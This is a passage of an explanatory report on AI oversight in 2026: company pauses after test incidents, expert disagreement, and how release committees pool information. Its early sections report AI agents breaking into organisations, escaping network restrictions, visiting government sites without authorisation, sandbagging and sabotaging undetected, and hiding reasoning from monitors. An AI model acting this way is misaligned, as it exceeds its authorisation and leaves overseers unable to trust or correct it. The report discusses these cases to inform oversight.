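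According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests indicated that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI therefore seems to have had adequate safeguards for customers' use of its models but run its own tests without them. Testers have a reason to remove safeguards, because they cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. But removing them makes it more important to isolate the test environment.

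OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for its next flagship, Astra. It used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the pause on 18 August. Larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, stayed on hold longer. OpenAI restarted the biggest of them on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements for the training environment and judging that it met them.

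Other companies then disclosed incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so Anthropic too had missed break-ins for months, though it found them by searching its own records. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked.

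Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had also stopped its external cyber tests and, for several weeks, suspended training in its riskier environments. These steps were narrower than a full halt. Fortune (2026) noted in September that both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models while they investigated.

### From "cannot rule out" to release in four weeks

On 7 August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework requires safeguards at that level while a model is still in development, so the statement had immediate consequences. No one had to establish first whether Astra was that dangerous. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls.

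On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI suspected that some of the material had been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

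OpenAI treated Astra as Critical on suspicion for about three and a half weeks, and the company's own later finding justified the precaution and the delay. One case is little evidence of how often such suspicions prove correct. Anthropic's suspicion from May 2025 has never been publicly confirmed or ruled out in the same way.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after it announced the designation. That gave outsiders about one day to use that evidence to object to the release of the first Critical model. OpenAI limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people doing defensive work. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, the public version refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters and monitoring were meant to catch forbidden requests that the model failed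 to refuse.

The evidence on whether Astra would misbehave on its own was mixed. OpenAI had modified the hardest tasks from the July evaluation by placing tempting but forbidden targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But on the day of release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

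OpenAI answered that Astra had been instructed to do these things, and that in its other tests the model broke safety restrictions less often than the older one. This is a fair argument for release, but a clean test result is weaker evidence when a model is better at hiding its reasoning. A trap modelled on what happened in July mainly shows that the model will not do the same thing again. Altman seemed aware of how much was unsettled. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said that week, as quoted in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

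OpenAI does not name the people who approved the release, or mention anyone who opposed it, in either of its two September documents. An outsider would learn more about the quality of the decision from knowing whether the Safety Advisory Group was unanimous about Astra, and how long the board's Safety and Security Committee had with the evidence, than from another benchmark score.

### A second pause, and a model held back

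On 20 September, about three weeks after the new controls took effect, an agent in a training run got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to other episodes, in which agents had visited US government websites without authorisation. Both the chatbot contact and the website visits may have contributed. OpenAI said that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

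This time OpenAI caught the agent itself, and the wider pause came at most five days after the incident, which is a clear improvement on July. But the condition for restarting was as loose as before, because the company only had to feel confident, as it had on 28 August.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain said that users want an agent that keeps going when a task gets difficult, which GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models, but that such an agent may also ignore a barrier that somebody put there on purpose.

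Beaumont reported that researchers at the company had voiced the security concerns behind the delay. This is the clearest public case in 2026 of OpenAI stopping after internal objections. It was also an easier decision than the others, because Astra was already on the market and OpenAI was delaying an improvement rather than a flagship. The government-website disclosures had also come out only days earlier. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, only seven weeks later.

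### Staff against management

Around the turn of the month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company suspected them of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story. The three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand or control.

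They then wrote an open letter to the board and the company's safety committees, asking OpenAI to keep its models open to monitoring and to protect internal debate. OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries the full statement). Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the investigation's findings. A company is entitled to guard its designs, but whichever account is true, a colleague with doubts about the next model may conclude that it is risky to raise them. OpenAI's safety committees depend on such people to report problems.

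Dissent at Anthropic was more public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned on 8 September and wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. In July, more than 1,300 employees of several AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools that could slow automated AI development.

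By late November the argument had moved to unreleased models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, that these were hard to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the monitors a cover story. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems. Others want the companies to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones.

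Two dozen anonymous sources, some of them outside the companies, cannot show how common these views are among thousands of employees. People who are content with a launch also have less reason to talk to a reporter. But the sources' account of hidden reasoning is consistent with what OpenAI had disclosed about Astra in September, which makes it more credible.

The executives do not deny the danger. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Executives and employees differ more on what to do with the model they have now, and on trust. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared that profit would come first. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements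 that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson objected to holding models inside the company, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The events of the summer support Anthropic on this point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, and so was Claude when it hacked three organisations. A committee that examines only public releases would have had no reason to look at either incident.

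In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, which forced the reversal of a board decision within days. As far as outsiders can tell, far fewer employees want a halt in 2026, and a researcher who leaves alone gives up influence over the next decision.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, from November to January. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

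Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require every company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, as he acknowledges in notes to his essay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

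Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption gave people a reason to doubt him. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic had already told investors, in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. If this is the same delay, the decision was at least five weeks old when Amodei announced it, and neither the rumours nor the Axios report can have caused it.

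The prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something, but objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Anthropic released its new products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as usual on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

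It is also unclear whether the delay hurt the company. Amodei called six weeks "substantial", given how close his competitors are. Investors were not alarmed, since the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Part of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day.

Amodei argues that only a law can make such measures industry-wide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei doesn't explain how he would notice this. Outside evaluators could help him notice. Since October, Anthropic has given METR's staff "employee-like access", but this excludes the designs of its models, which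 were what most worried the three dismissed OpenAI researchers.

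## Why do qualified experts disagree about the same AI system?

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* includes comments from three academics who all approved of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but disagreed about what should come next. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that slowing AI development "isn't the point" and wanted government regulation. Fazl Barez of Oxford saw real momentum for a slowdown. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London would slow the deployment of risky systems but continue the research.

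Experts whose estimates of a danger are far apart may still want the same precaution, so a committee that hears two specialists contradict each other needs to know exactly what they disagree about. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recounts a theorem by Robert Aumann, which shows that rational people who start from identical assumptions and know one another's estimates, and one another's rationality, must end up with the same estimate. Real experts start from different assumptions and often can't or won't share what they know, which gives the committee two places to look for the source of a disagreement.

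### Six sources of disagreement

Disagreements are easiest to resolve when people have seen different facts. OpenAI's safety staff had the test results for GPT-6.1 Astra, while the academics had a short public explanation. Baronchelli said that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Sharing the existing results would be enough to resolve this, without any new tests, though trade secrets or classification may prevent it.

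Two people can also read the same test differently. Suppose a model fails every time evaluators ask it to break into a protected system. One evaluator concludes that it can't, while another thinks the instructions were poor, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

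Even without deception, failures are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If a model succeeds on average once in 50 independent attempts, there is a 36% chance that 50 attempts will all fail (0.98^50). It takes about 150 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. Evaluators can run that many in a few days and also try better tools and prompts, but they can't show that nobody will ever find a prompt that works. A single success is much stronger evidence that the model can do the task, provided the answer was not in the training data.

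Experts also disagree about what a model should be compared with. In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic compared the jailbreak's results with what other public models could do, while an official compared those models with Mythos. For biological weapons, one expert may compare a novice using the new model with a novice using a search engine, and another with a novice using last year's model. The second comparison can make every new model look nearly harmless, even if small increases in risk add up to a large one over several models. Testers can often run a comparison within hours, but the committee has to choose which one.

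Experts may also disagree about how harm would happen. Someone who fears a lone criminal will test whether the safeguards stop that person. Baronchelli worries about groups of AI agents, because his research found that their behaviour can change with the size of the group in ways that tests of single agents can't always predict. He cited the coordinated attack on Hugging Face. Testers can examine a small group of agents in a few days, but they have no test for how thousands will behave among real companies, or how quickly people would notice and respond.

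Experts can also disagree because they differ on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose two committee members both put the chance that a model is dangerous at 5%. One thinks releasing a dangerous model would be 10 times as bad as stopping a safe one, and the other thinks 50 times. If stopping a safe model does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm of stopping is 0.95 for both members (95% of 1). The expected harm of releasing is 0.5 for the first (5% of 10) and 2.5 for the second (5% of 50). The first should vote to release and the second to stop, although they agree on every fact about the model. A test could lower both their estimates from 5% to 2%, but it would not show how bad releasing a dangerous model would be.

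Some experts also have a stake in the answer. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears about AI "made up" in September 2026. Nvidia profits from the industry's rapid growth. Companies calling for controls might also gain if the rules kept out cheaper Chinese models, though the article describes this as speculation. When an expert has an interest in a claim, it is worth having someone else repeat the test, even though the interest doesn't make the claim false. If nobody can test the claim, a committee has to rely more on the speaker's motives and record.

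### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested whether experts would agree if they had enough time to talk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, and only two were specialists. Most of the concerned group worked on AI safety or related research.

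*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in which sceptics and people concerned about AI risk read background material, debated online and summarised each other's views on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had begun to respond to AI risk.

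Both the sceptics and the concerned participants thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far beyond humans in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that endanger people, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain these differences, because each side could state the other's best arguments fairly well.

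The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding a 1% chance. If it came, their median estimate of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%, still far below the other side's.

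The reason is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1%, because a higher chance would by itself justify an estimate above 0.1%. The sceptics and the concerned group also trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted long chains of theory. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

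One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds. A committee that consults three experts from the same circle may therefore hear something closer to one opinion.

Each side had only eleven people, and the institute chose them because they disagreed. They were also arguing about the year 2100, whereas an oversight body usually has to decide about one model over the next few months. Experts may agree more on such questions. The institute's chief executive wrote in a forum discussion, *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, that superforecasters and specialists tend to be "relatively aligned" on AI's biological and cyber risks. This remark is weak evidence because some of the research behind it was unpublished and the institute promotes itself partly through such work.

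### What surveys and forecasts add

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the points on which the two were incompatible. On extinction risk, 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts, but only 19% were about present facts and 11% about values. For example, Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

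The low figure for values probably understates how much they matter in an oversight body's disagreements. Hardly anyone defends extinction, so people debating it have little room to differ on values, whereas people deciding on a launch must weigh harm to some against benefits to others. On employment, the same method showed that Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs but partly disagree about values, including whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent government action. Podcast guests also often don't state their values, so the language models had to infer them.

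Unfamiliarity with AI safety research may explain some of the disagreement. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about 10% of those he contacted. Their answers clustered around two views: that AI is a tool people can control, and that it is an agent they may not be able to control. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

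Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the survey can't establish this, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Respondents who read a short passage about AI risk hardly changed their views. Respondents also agreed more than the division into two camps suggests. Although 43% thought people overstate catastrophic risks, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least about a fifth must have held both opinions.

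Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. On this less extreme question, the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, with a median estimate of 70% compared with 62%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

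The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI could match or surpass the best humans by 2030. Two experts who accept both figures could still seem to disagree widely if each assumed a different pace of progress without saying so.

A median forecast also doesn't show the spread around it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty would therefore remain even if every expert adopted the same central estimate.

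Panel members used Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos to support opposite forecasts. Those who expected governments to soon restrict a model's release took the decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a longer wait argued that governments don't need to act if companies restrain themselves. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came two days after the survey closed, but the institute did not count it because the models had already been released.

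Past accuracy gives a committee little help in choosing whom to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, only some of which were about AI. One AI question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but Bengio and colleagues note that leading systems had already reached that standard by February 2026. The specialists were closer, though still years off, and one such question is weak evidence for preferring them.

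### What follows from wide disagreement

When experts disagree about whether a risk is 0.1% or 20%, someone who has no idea which expert is right should not simply adopt the lower number. The midpoint is about 10%. Discounting the risk is reasonable only if the higher estimate has a specific fault, for instance if the supposedly new ability turns out to exist in older models. Some argue that a risk is too speculative to act on when experts disagree this much, but that treats a lack of consensus as evidence that the true figure is low.

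Others argue that disagreement is a reason for precaution. They assume that a missed hazard would do much more harm than an unnecessary stop, and that stopping would reduce the danger. Neither is always true. Stopping does little, for example, if an attacker has an equally good model from elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. And if disagreement alone were enough to stop a model, a competitor could stop one by finding an expert to object.

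When experts disagree about a risk, the gap between their estimates matters less than whether the lowest credible estimate is high enough to justify a precaution. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk. Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. On a committee with the concerned participants, these two sceptics could have quickly agreed to some precautions.

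### Questions for the first hour

No study has tested a list of questions on an AI oversight body, but the research suggests some that a committee could cover in an hour. The most useful first question is what each expert would recommend if the other's estimate were correct. If neither recommendation changes, the experts weigh the consequences differently, have different interests, or already agree on the decision, so the committee can stop arguing about the probability.

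If the recommendations change, the committee can ask what evidence each expert has seen that the other has not, and let them share it immediately. It can then ask what each expert is comparing the model with, what period they are considering, and how fast they assume AI will progress. The answers will resolve some apparent conflicts. If a test result is disputed, the people who ran the test should say how many attempts they made, which tools the model had, and whether it could have detected that it was being tested.

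Each expert should then describe, step by step, how the model would lead to harm, and point to the step the other side doubts. This usually takes a few minutes and shows whether they disagree about the model itself or about how criminals, companies and governments would behave. Experts should also declare what they or their employers stand to gain, preferably in writing before the meeting.

The committee should also ask each expert what result would change their recommendation and could be obtained before the deadline. If both name the same test, the committee should have someone run it, and a short delay is easy to justify. If neither can name one, more days of testing are unlikely to resolve the disagreement, and the members will have to decide how much risk to accept.

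## How can a committee use knowledge that no member holds alone?

Disagreement between specialists alerts a committee to a problem, but nothing alerts it when every member favours release and each holds one fact that would have changed the others' minds. A biologist on the committee can't check the security team's claims, a lawyer can't check the claims of either, and each may assume that a colleague would have spoken up if something were wrong.

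Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. The group's combined facts favour one option, but each member's own facts favour another. The members can find the right answer only by pooling what each of them alone knows.

### Three facts that matter only together

Suppose three specialists must decide on Friday whether an AI model goes on sale on Monday. All three have read the same summary, which gives two facts in favour of release: the model refused 99% of dangerous requests in the standard tests, and the previous version has been on sale for six months without a known incident.

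Each of them also knows something not in the summary. The security specialist knows that a tester found an odd phrasing that gets past the model's refusals. She isn't alarmed, because a separate filter checks answers about biology before users see them. The biologist knows that the model, with its refusals switched off, gave advice that would help a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. He isn't alarmed either, because the model refuses such questions. The head of operations knows that the filter won't work on the new servers for the first two weeks, but she has read that the model refuses nearly everything dangerous.

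Each reservation is minor if the other protections hold, so all three members vote for release. Together, these facts mean that for two weeks anyone who finds the phrasing can get the advice, with no filter to stop it. If the members had shared what they knew, they would probably have waited two weeks or blocked biology questions until the filter worked.

A longer discussion might not have helped. Any of three people can bring up a fact from the summary, but a private fact comes up only if the one person who knows it remembers it and thinks it worth the others' time. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* points out that groups also tend to repeat arguments everyone already knows. Someone who already favours release also has little reason to raise an awkward detail that she believes a colleague has covered.

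### What groups do in the laboratory

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports the experiment that started this line of research. Groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. The other two each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 15 of those groups (83%) chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. Each member read a different two, so the four members together had all eight. Only 7 of these groups (18%) chose A.

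Discussion did not correct members' preferences in the groups with split information. Between a fifth and a quarter of members preferred A beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. All seven groups that chose him had, by chance, started with at least two members who already favoured him. Groups whose members began divided between the two rivals did no better, although Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to make them share more. The experimenters had even told the students that others in their group might have different information.

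Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) later combined 65 studies of this kind. According to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split than when everyone had all of it. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!*, report two more findings from the combined analysis. Decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how much of the private information came up at all, but at only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on it (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). So it seems more important for a committee to bring up every private fact once than to dwell on a few of them.

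Discussing what everyone already knows may add very little to a committee's decision. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts all three members already knew, but how well they chose depended only on how much they discussed facts known to just one member.

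Sharing all the facts is not enough either. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave people misleading partial information about a hiring decision, then the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. Most still missed the right answer. Nicholson and colleagues cite a later calculation that almost half of all groups would fail even after a complete exchange, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they came with. In the invented example, the biologist might hear about the broken filter and think only that two weeks is a short time.

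Most of these experiments used students, short tasks and puzzles with a built-in right answer. Stasser and Titus defined the best candidate as the one the group's information supported, and noted that this information can be incomplete. A real committee doesn't know whether a hidden fact exists, or whether it would favour stopping or releasing the system. The students also handed in their papers before the discussion and argued from memory, which a safety committee doesn't have to do. But they had nothing to gain by keeping quiet, unlike a manager whose results for the year depend on the launch. The figures are therefore no guide to how often an AI oversight body would fail, but the reasons people don't share what only they know apply at least as strongly there.

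### Getting private facts into the discussion

One remedy is to tell all the members what each of them knows about. Nicholson and colleagues list this among the few methods that have improved both information sharing and the decision. It probably works because members know whom to ask, and because a fact that only one member knows carries more weight when that member is responsible for the subject. For example, a chair could announce at the start that the head of operations will report every safeguard that won't be running on launch day. The head of operations then has to mention the filter, whether or not she thinks it matters.

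People who have worked together seem to pool some of their separate knowledge without being prompted. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes an experiment in which small groups tried to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included acquaintances did best when each member had clues of their own. A panel put together in an afternoon, like the officials and executives on the calls about Fable 5, starts at a disadvantage just when its members are most likely to know different things.

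It also helps if members write down what they know before the meeting, rather than what they prefer. According to the psychology blog post *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, people who try to recall the relevant information beforehand are more likely to mention what only they know. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 61% of participants solved the problem when they didn't know their colleagues' preferences, compared with 28% of those who had heard them. Hearing the preferences lowered the success rate even when one of them was for the right answer. Among face-to-face groups, 40% succeeded if they exchanged facts before preferences, and 7% if they began with preferences.

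A committee that circulates members' written recommendations before the meeting may therefore make things worse. It would do better to circulate each member's facts and keep the recommendations sealed until everyone has discussed the facts. This takes little time, since a member can list three or four facts in ten minutes.

Having the chair speak last applies the same reasoning to the person whose opinion the others are most likely to follow. The evidence for this rule is indirect, because the experiments concerned the preferences of fellow group members, not those of a superior. The rule is sensible because a chief executive's view should carry more weight than a fellow student's, but we can't tell from these experiments how much a committee would gain from it. The rule also does little good if everyone already knows what the chair wants. For example, OpenAI's executives in effect gave their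 view first when they answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule.

Nicholson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which groups did better when they had to rank all the options. A release committee using this method would rank full release, release to vetted customers and a two-week delay, instead of voting yes or no. In the invented example, anyone who had to explain why a short delay came last would have to consider what might change in two weeks.

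Nicholson and colleagues tested a remedy adapted from the premortem. Members imagine that the decision they have just made has gone badly wrong, explain why, and then look for ways to prevent it. In a simulated hiring decision, this improved both the exchange of information and the choice. The method suits a safety committee because it gives people who voted for release a reason to mention what worried them. The head of operations can name the missing filter as the cause of an imagined disaster without accusing anyone of recklessness or changing her vote first.

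However, in the experiments that Nicholson and colleagues reviewed, neither changing the size of the group nor making it more accountable to an outside audience improved the exchange of information or the decision. A company may have good reasons to add two members to its safety committee and promise to publish the minutes, but it shouldn't expect either step to bring out what each member alone knows.

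### Organised disagreement

A committee can also arrange for someone to argue against its preferred option. In devil's advocacy, one member or subgroup criticizes the plan, whatever they privately think of it. In dialectical inquiry, two subgroups take the same information, build complete plans on opposite assumptions, and debate them before the whole group decides.

In a 1986 laboratory study, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared these two methods with ordinary consensus-seeking. Both led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was better than devil's advocacy at bringing out sound assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of such experiments found more consistent support for devil's advocacy than for dialectical inquiry.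 Devil's advocacy also takes less time, because the group has to prepare only one plan.

Neither method was designed mainly to bring out private facts, and the results on hidden profiles are mixed. *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit of a devil's advocate may shrink when the private facts are better hidden. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues gave every option its own advocate. These groups brought up more private information than groups without advocates, but made no better decisions.

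The invented example suggests why a devil's advocate might fail. If he knows only the summary, he will attack the 99% figure, and his colleagues will reply that no model refuses everything. He can't bring up a broken filter he has never heard of. A subgroup that had to prepare a serious plan for a two-week delay would be more likely to learn about the filter, because it would need to ask each department what it could finish in that time.

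In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, a dissenter who sincerely thought the majority was wrong prompted people to think of more and better solutions than someone playing the part did. Nicholson and colleagues list minority dissent among the methods that have improved both information sharing and decisions on hidden profiles. One likely reason is that sincere dissenters often disagree because they know something the others don't, and they keep arguing after the others have answered their first objection. People may also discount an argument if they know the speaker was told to make it.

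A committee can't appoint a sincere dissenter, but it can choose members who have disagreed before and ask for objections in a way that makes them seem normal. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues cite, groups that expected their members to think critically did better on a hidden profile task than groups that valued consensus. If no member dissents at the meeting, an appointed critic is still better than none, provided the critic has time to question the specialists beforehand. The committee can still go ahead after hearing an objection, and how much power an objection should have is a separate question.

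### Deciding on a specialist's word

Even after a good discussion, the person deciding often can't judge the evidence. Treasury Secretary Bessent was in that position with the Fable 5 jailbreak, and most company directors would be too. A longer report may not help a director who can't follow a short one on software exploits.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that deciders should have to show how far they understand what they are approving. They start from the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A good safety case used to be a sign that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues think that sign is becoming less reliable, because reviewers have less time and AI can now produce coherent-looking documents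 that nobody has understood.

Under this proposal, the specialists first write down why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. They must connect the argument to evidence, compare it with knowledge from other fields, and identify its simplifications, explaining why each is close enough to the truth. The decider then prepares a personal statement claiming to understand four things well enough to decide: the argument that the system is safe, the system and its surroundings, the decision and the consequences if it is wrong, and why this is the right decision to be making. A decider who fails on the fourth fails altogether, because a person can understand a release plan perfectly and never ask whether a restricted release would have been enough.

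For each of the four, the decider has to demonstrate five abilities. Barrett and colleagues wrote sample tests for an imaginary robot maker that wants to use an AI coding agent:

| Ability | A sample test |
|---|---|
| Reason | Rebuild, with the safety case closed, the ways in which the agent's code could end up hurting someone |
| Explain | Describe the system to a colleague without notes, so that the colleague can correctly restate the hazards and controls |
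| Predict | Write down how the risks would shift under six changes kept secret until the test, such as half the capacity for human oversight, and get at least five right or well reasoned |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis |
| Revise | Name the evidence that would reverse the recommendation |

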